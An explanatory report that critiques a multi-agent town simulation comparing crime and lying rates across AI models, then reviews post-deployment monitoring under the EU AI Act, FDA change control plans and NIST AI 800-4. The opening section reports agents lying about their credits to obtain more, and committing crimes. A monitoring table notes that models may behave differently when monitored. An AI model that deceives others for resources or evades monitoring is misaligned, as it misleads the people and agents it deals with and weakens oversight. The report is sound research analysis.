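Every agent in the GPT-5-mini town died, yet the town would look like one of the safest if only crimes were counted. Its agents committed few crimes, but they also never coordinated or held a vote. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In nearly all of these lies, an agent asked others for credits, the town's currency, and claimed to have none when the records showed that it did.

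The Claude agents told 18 lies partly because they lived longer than the Grok agents. Ten Claude agents over 15 days make 150 agent-days, which gives a rate of 0.12 lies per agent-day. The Grok agents told four lies in at most 40 agent-days before they all died, a rate of at least 0.10. The Gemini agents lived as long as the Claude agents but told fewer confirmed lies, so survival doesn't explain the difference between those two groups.

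All of these counts are uncertain. A language model searched the logs for possible lies, and the researchers checked what it found against the town's records. In the mixed town, they could confirm only 12 of the 28 possible lies. For example, the model had labelled true reports of theft as invented. It probably missed some lies as well.

### The same models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. They compared how often each model committed crimes in a town of its own and in the town it shared with other models.

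| Model | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Only the change in Grok is large. Its agents committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, compared with about 105 expected at the rate from their own town. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but the rate from the Grok town covers at most four days, when ten agents with the same tendencies could attack one another and retaliate. One violent exchange can lead to dozens more, so the 105 expected crimes are not independent events.

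The researchers take the increase in crime among Claude agents as a sign that being around badly behaved agents can also make a model behave worse. But the increase consists of three crimes in 8,168 actions, which is enough to show that Claude agents can break the rules, but not that the agents around them caused it.

Akkil and colleagues also say that crime rates varied with the agent's model, not its role in the town. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town don't fit this claim well, because two of them committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes and the third committed only three. Agents with the same model in the same town can therefore behave very differently, perhaps because of their roles or because an early quarrel escalated.

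The total number of crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. Seven of the ten agents also died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes and fewer potential victims.

The researchers ran each town several times and say the overall outcome was the same each time, but the numbers varied. They report one representative run per town, so readers can't tell whether the Grok town always died out within four days or how many agents usually survived in the mixed one. A single fire or vote affects all ten agents in a town, so they don't count as ten separate tests. The models were cheaper versions, not each company's strongest.

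The towns had diverged within the first week, which Akkil and colleagues take as a sign that operators could predict trouble early. To test that, they would have to make predictions about new towns before seeing how they end. They also need a more controlled experiment to test how the other agents in a town affect an agent's behavior. They could place one Grok agent among nine Claude agents in some towns and among nine Gemini agents in others, keep its role the same, and run each kind of town at least ten times.

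## What regulators require after a system is approved

Most of the tests described so far were voluntary, and road-safety regulators acted on driverless cars mainly after something had gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires the makers of some systems to keep checking them for as long as they are in use, although its main rules do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers get approval for future updates in advance.

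### Consistent performance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for two groups of "high-risk" systems: those used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cars fall under separate EU legislation, so most of the Act does not apply to driverless taxis. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

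Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. But the article sets no limit on how far accuracy may fall. If a provider declares 95% accuracy and the system is at 91% two years later, it is unclear from the text whether the system has performed consistently.

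Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a system selects benefit claims for inspection, and 5% of claims are fraudulent in both of the districts it covers. If it selects 800 claims in the first district and 200 in the second, inspectors will find about 40 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. A system that learns from those totals will estimate that the first district has four times as much fraud, and will select even more claims there.

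That rule may not cover every system that has this problem. *Recital 128*, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A model that changes only when engineers retrain it once a year on the same skewed records does not obviously fit that description, though it has the same feedback loop.

*Article 72* (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to find out whether the system still meets the requirements and whether it needs correcting. Much of the data has to come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. For example, a company that sells a sepsis alarm cannot tell how many cases the alarm misses unless hospitals share their records.

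Providers must separately report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Gradual drift may never lead to such a report. If a screening system's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, it misses twice as many patients, but no single missed patient shows that anything has changed, so only the monitoring under Article 72 is likely to reveal the decline.

### When an update needs a new assessment

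A high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

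Under *Article 43.4* of the Act, reprinted on myctrl.tools, changes to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The table applies these rules to invented cases.

| Event | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital starts to treat sicker patients, and a frozen model becomes less accurate | No | Nobody has changed the system |
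| The provider retrains the model as it planned in the first assessment | No | The assessment foresaw the change |
| The provider starts to sell an eye-screening system for a second disease | Yes, unless the first assessment covered it | The intended purpose is different |
| A company replaces the hosted language model inside a recruitment system | Perhaps | It depends on the plan and on whether the system still meets the requirements |

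Drift can make a model much less accurate even when no one has modified it. The rule on new assessments does not apply in that case, so the provider has to notice the decline through monitoring and correct it.

In the last case, a provider can't know whether a new language model affects compliance until it has tested the whole system again, and the company that hosts the model may not announce the change. Recital 128 also appears stricter than the definition. It calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. Recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves. IPEX, a website on which EU parliaments exchange documents, lists guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation.

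### Later dates and missing standards

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026.

The reason was that the standards were late. These technical documents turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a company can test, and a provider that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The first proposal would have tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards, according to a summary from the Austrian Parliament. But the final law sets fixed dates, and its preamble says only that the European Commission should have the supporting documents ready in time. If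 the standards are late again, providers will have to meet the requirements without them.

The regulation also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

The postponement does not mention Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, therefore lists the monitoring duty as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The duty may not bind many providers yet, because the article of the Act that defines high-risk systems was postponed.

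Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model with no additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers a reason not to update an ageing model. Retraining often restores lost accuracy, as the backtests showed, but if it counts as a significant change, the provider has to meet all the requirements at once.

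### Agreeing on updates in advance

A maker that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to submit the new version to the FDA for review, which discourages it from retraining a model every few months. Since the law changed in December 2022, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission each time. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

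Suppose a company sells a system that screens photographs of the eye, and it expects clinics to buy new cameras. Its plan could allow only retraining on images from those cameras. Before each release, the company would test the new version on 2,000 images from clinics that had no part in the training. It could release the update only if sensitivity was at least 94% and specificity at least 93%; otherwise it would keep the old version. Detecting a second disease would be outside the plan and need a new submission.

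If the plan instead let each version be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, six updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 89% without breaking any rule. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA first approved, prevents this.

A change control plan governs the changes a maker makes to its model, but it doesn't by itself show whether an unchanged model is getting worse. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on that problem, including how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, where the data should come from, and what should trigger a response. The request did not set any requirements.

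### What 216 people told a US standards agency

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected similar questions about AI in general in its report NIST AI 800-4. For the report, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal employees, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers and sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring.

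| Kind of monitoring | Question | One of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No established baselines |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | Are outputs clear and useful to people? | Users ignore surveys, or only unhappy ones reply |
| Security | Can the system resist attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
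| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people? | Harm may be spread too thinly to see in any one case |

To detect drift, an organisation needs a baseline and a threshold at which a decline in performance leads to action. Participants asked how to establish both. Many organisations also lack ground truth, the verified answers needed to check a system's outputs. Some declines appear only over a long period, so someone has to pay for extra record-keeping long before it reveals them.

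One participant asked how monitoring for drift changes when operators respond to its results more quickly. If staff correct every small decline within days, the record will show steady performance, but it won't show how the system would perform if they stopped making those corrections.

NIST AI 800-4 documents gaps but sets no rules, such as a required test, schedule or pass mark. Its evidence consists of opinions and published papers, so it shows which problems people raised but not how common they are. The review of papers ended in June 2025, before most of the failures of hosted models and long-running agents described in earlier sections.

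### How much monitoring is worth its cost

Makers have good reason to oppose detailed rules before standards exist, because a company that builds a monitoring system now may have to rebuild it later. The EU's own regulation states that the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. A single template may also suit neither an eye-screening system nor a recruitment tool. Many medical device makers already monitor their products under other laws, and activeMind.legal's *Article 72* shows that the Act lets them add AI to their existing plans if they provide equivalent protection.

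Critics can answer that flexibility makes results hard to compare. If two companies define a missed case differently, a hospital can't tell whose system has declined more. The dispute over the definition of sepsis shows how much such choices can matter. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and colleagues also object to the Act's reliance on older product laws, which they argue leads to risks being classified without adequate attention to those specific to AI.

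Hospitals and other deployers complain that monitoring can shift work onto them, because they have to supply the records and often the experts who decide what the right answer was. Participants in the NIST workshops also said that approval for a field study can take months, even when the study is exempt from the usual review of research on people.

### How often to test

Participants in the NIST workshops did not agree on how often to test, or on whether to test on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events. Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a hospital can afford to have experts label 1,200 cases a year, and its system was 90% accurate when it was approved. The table uses the same calculation as for the daily panel of 78 questions and treats the 90% as exact.

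| Checks per year | Cases per check | Smallest fall a check can reliably detect | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2.4 points | 5% |
| 4 | 300 | 4.8 points | 19% |
| 12 | 100 | 8.4 points | 46% |

If the hospital checks once a year, it can detect a small decline but may learn of it eleven months late. Monthly checks reveal a large decline sooner, but the hospital will miss most small ones and investigate more false alarms. It can avoid part of this trade-off by checking each month for large declines and also combining the last twelve months of results to look for small ones.

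For known changes, such as a new model version or a new scanner, it makes more sense to test when the change happens. Scheduled tests are still necessary for changes that nobody announces.

### Who should test, and what they should publish

A maker knows its system best and can compare results from many customers. But it also profits from good results, and a NIST participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal monitoring. The sepsis alarm supports that concern, since hospital researchers found that it performed much worse than its developer had reported.

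Deployers have the most relevant cases, but many lack the staff to analyse them. Participants warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could overlook problems and become overconfident in its system. Outside testers are more independent, but they depend on others for data and often evaluate a system only once. One way to combine these roles would be for a hospital to supply the records, an outside group to draw a random sample and have experts label it, and the maker to pay. The checks on India's eye-screening programme worked partly this way, although the maker's employees took part in the analysis.

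The AI Act gives the public little access to monitoring results. A provider must state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the monitoring plan goes into the technical documentation, which is mainly for authorities and assessors. Article 72 doesn't require the provider to publish what it finds.

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. Rao and colleagues cite trade secrets, legal liability and logs that contain personal data, and note that even timestamps can help identify a user. These are good reasons to withhold individual records but weaker reasons to withhold totals. A provider could publish its system's sensitivity at each site every year, along with the number of cases and the definition it used. Hospitals might object that a low figure reflects sicker patients rather than a worse system, as it partly did for the sepsis alarm, so the provider would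 also need to describe each site's mix of patients.
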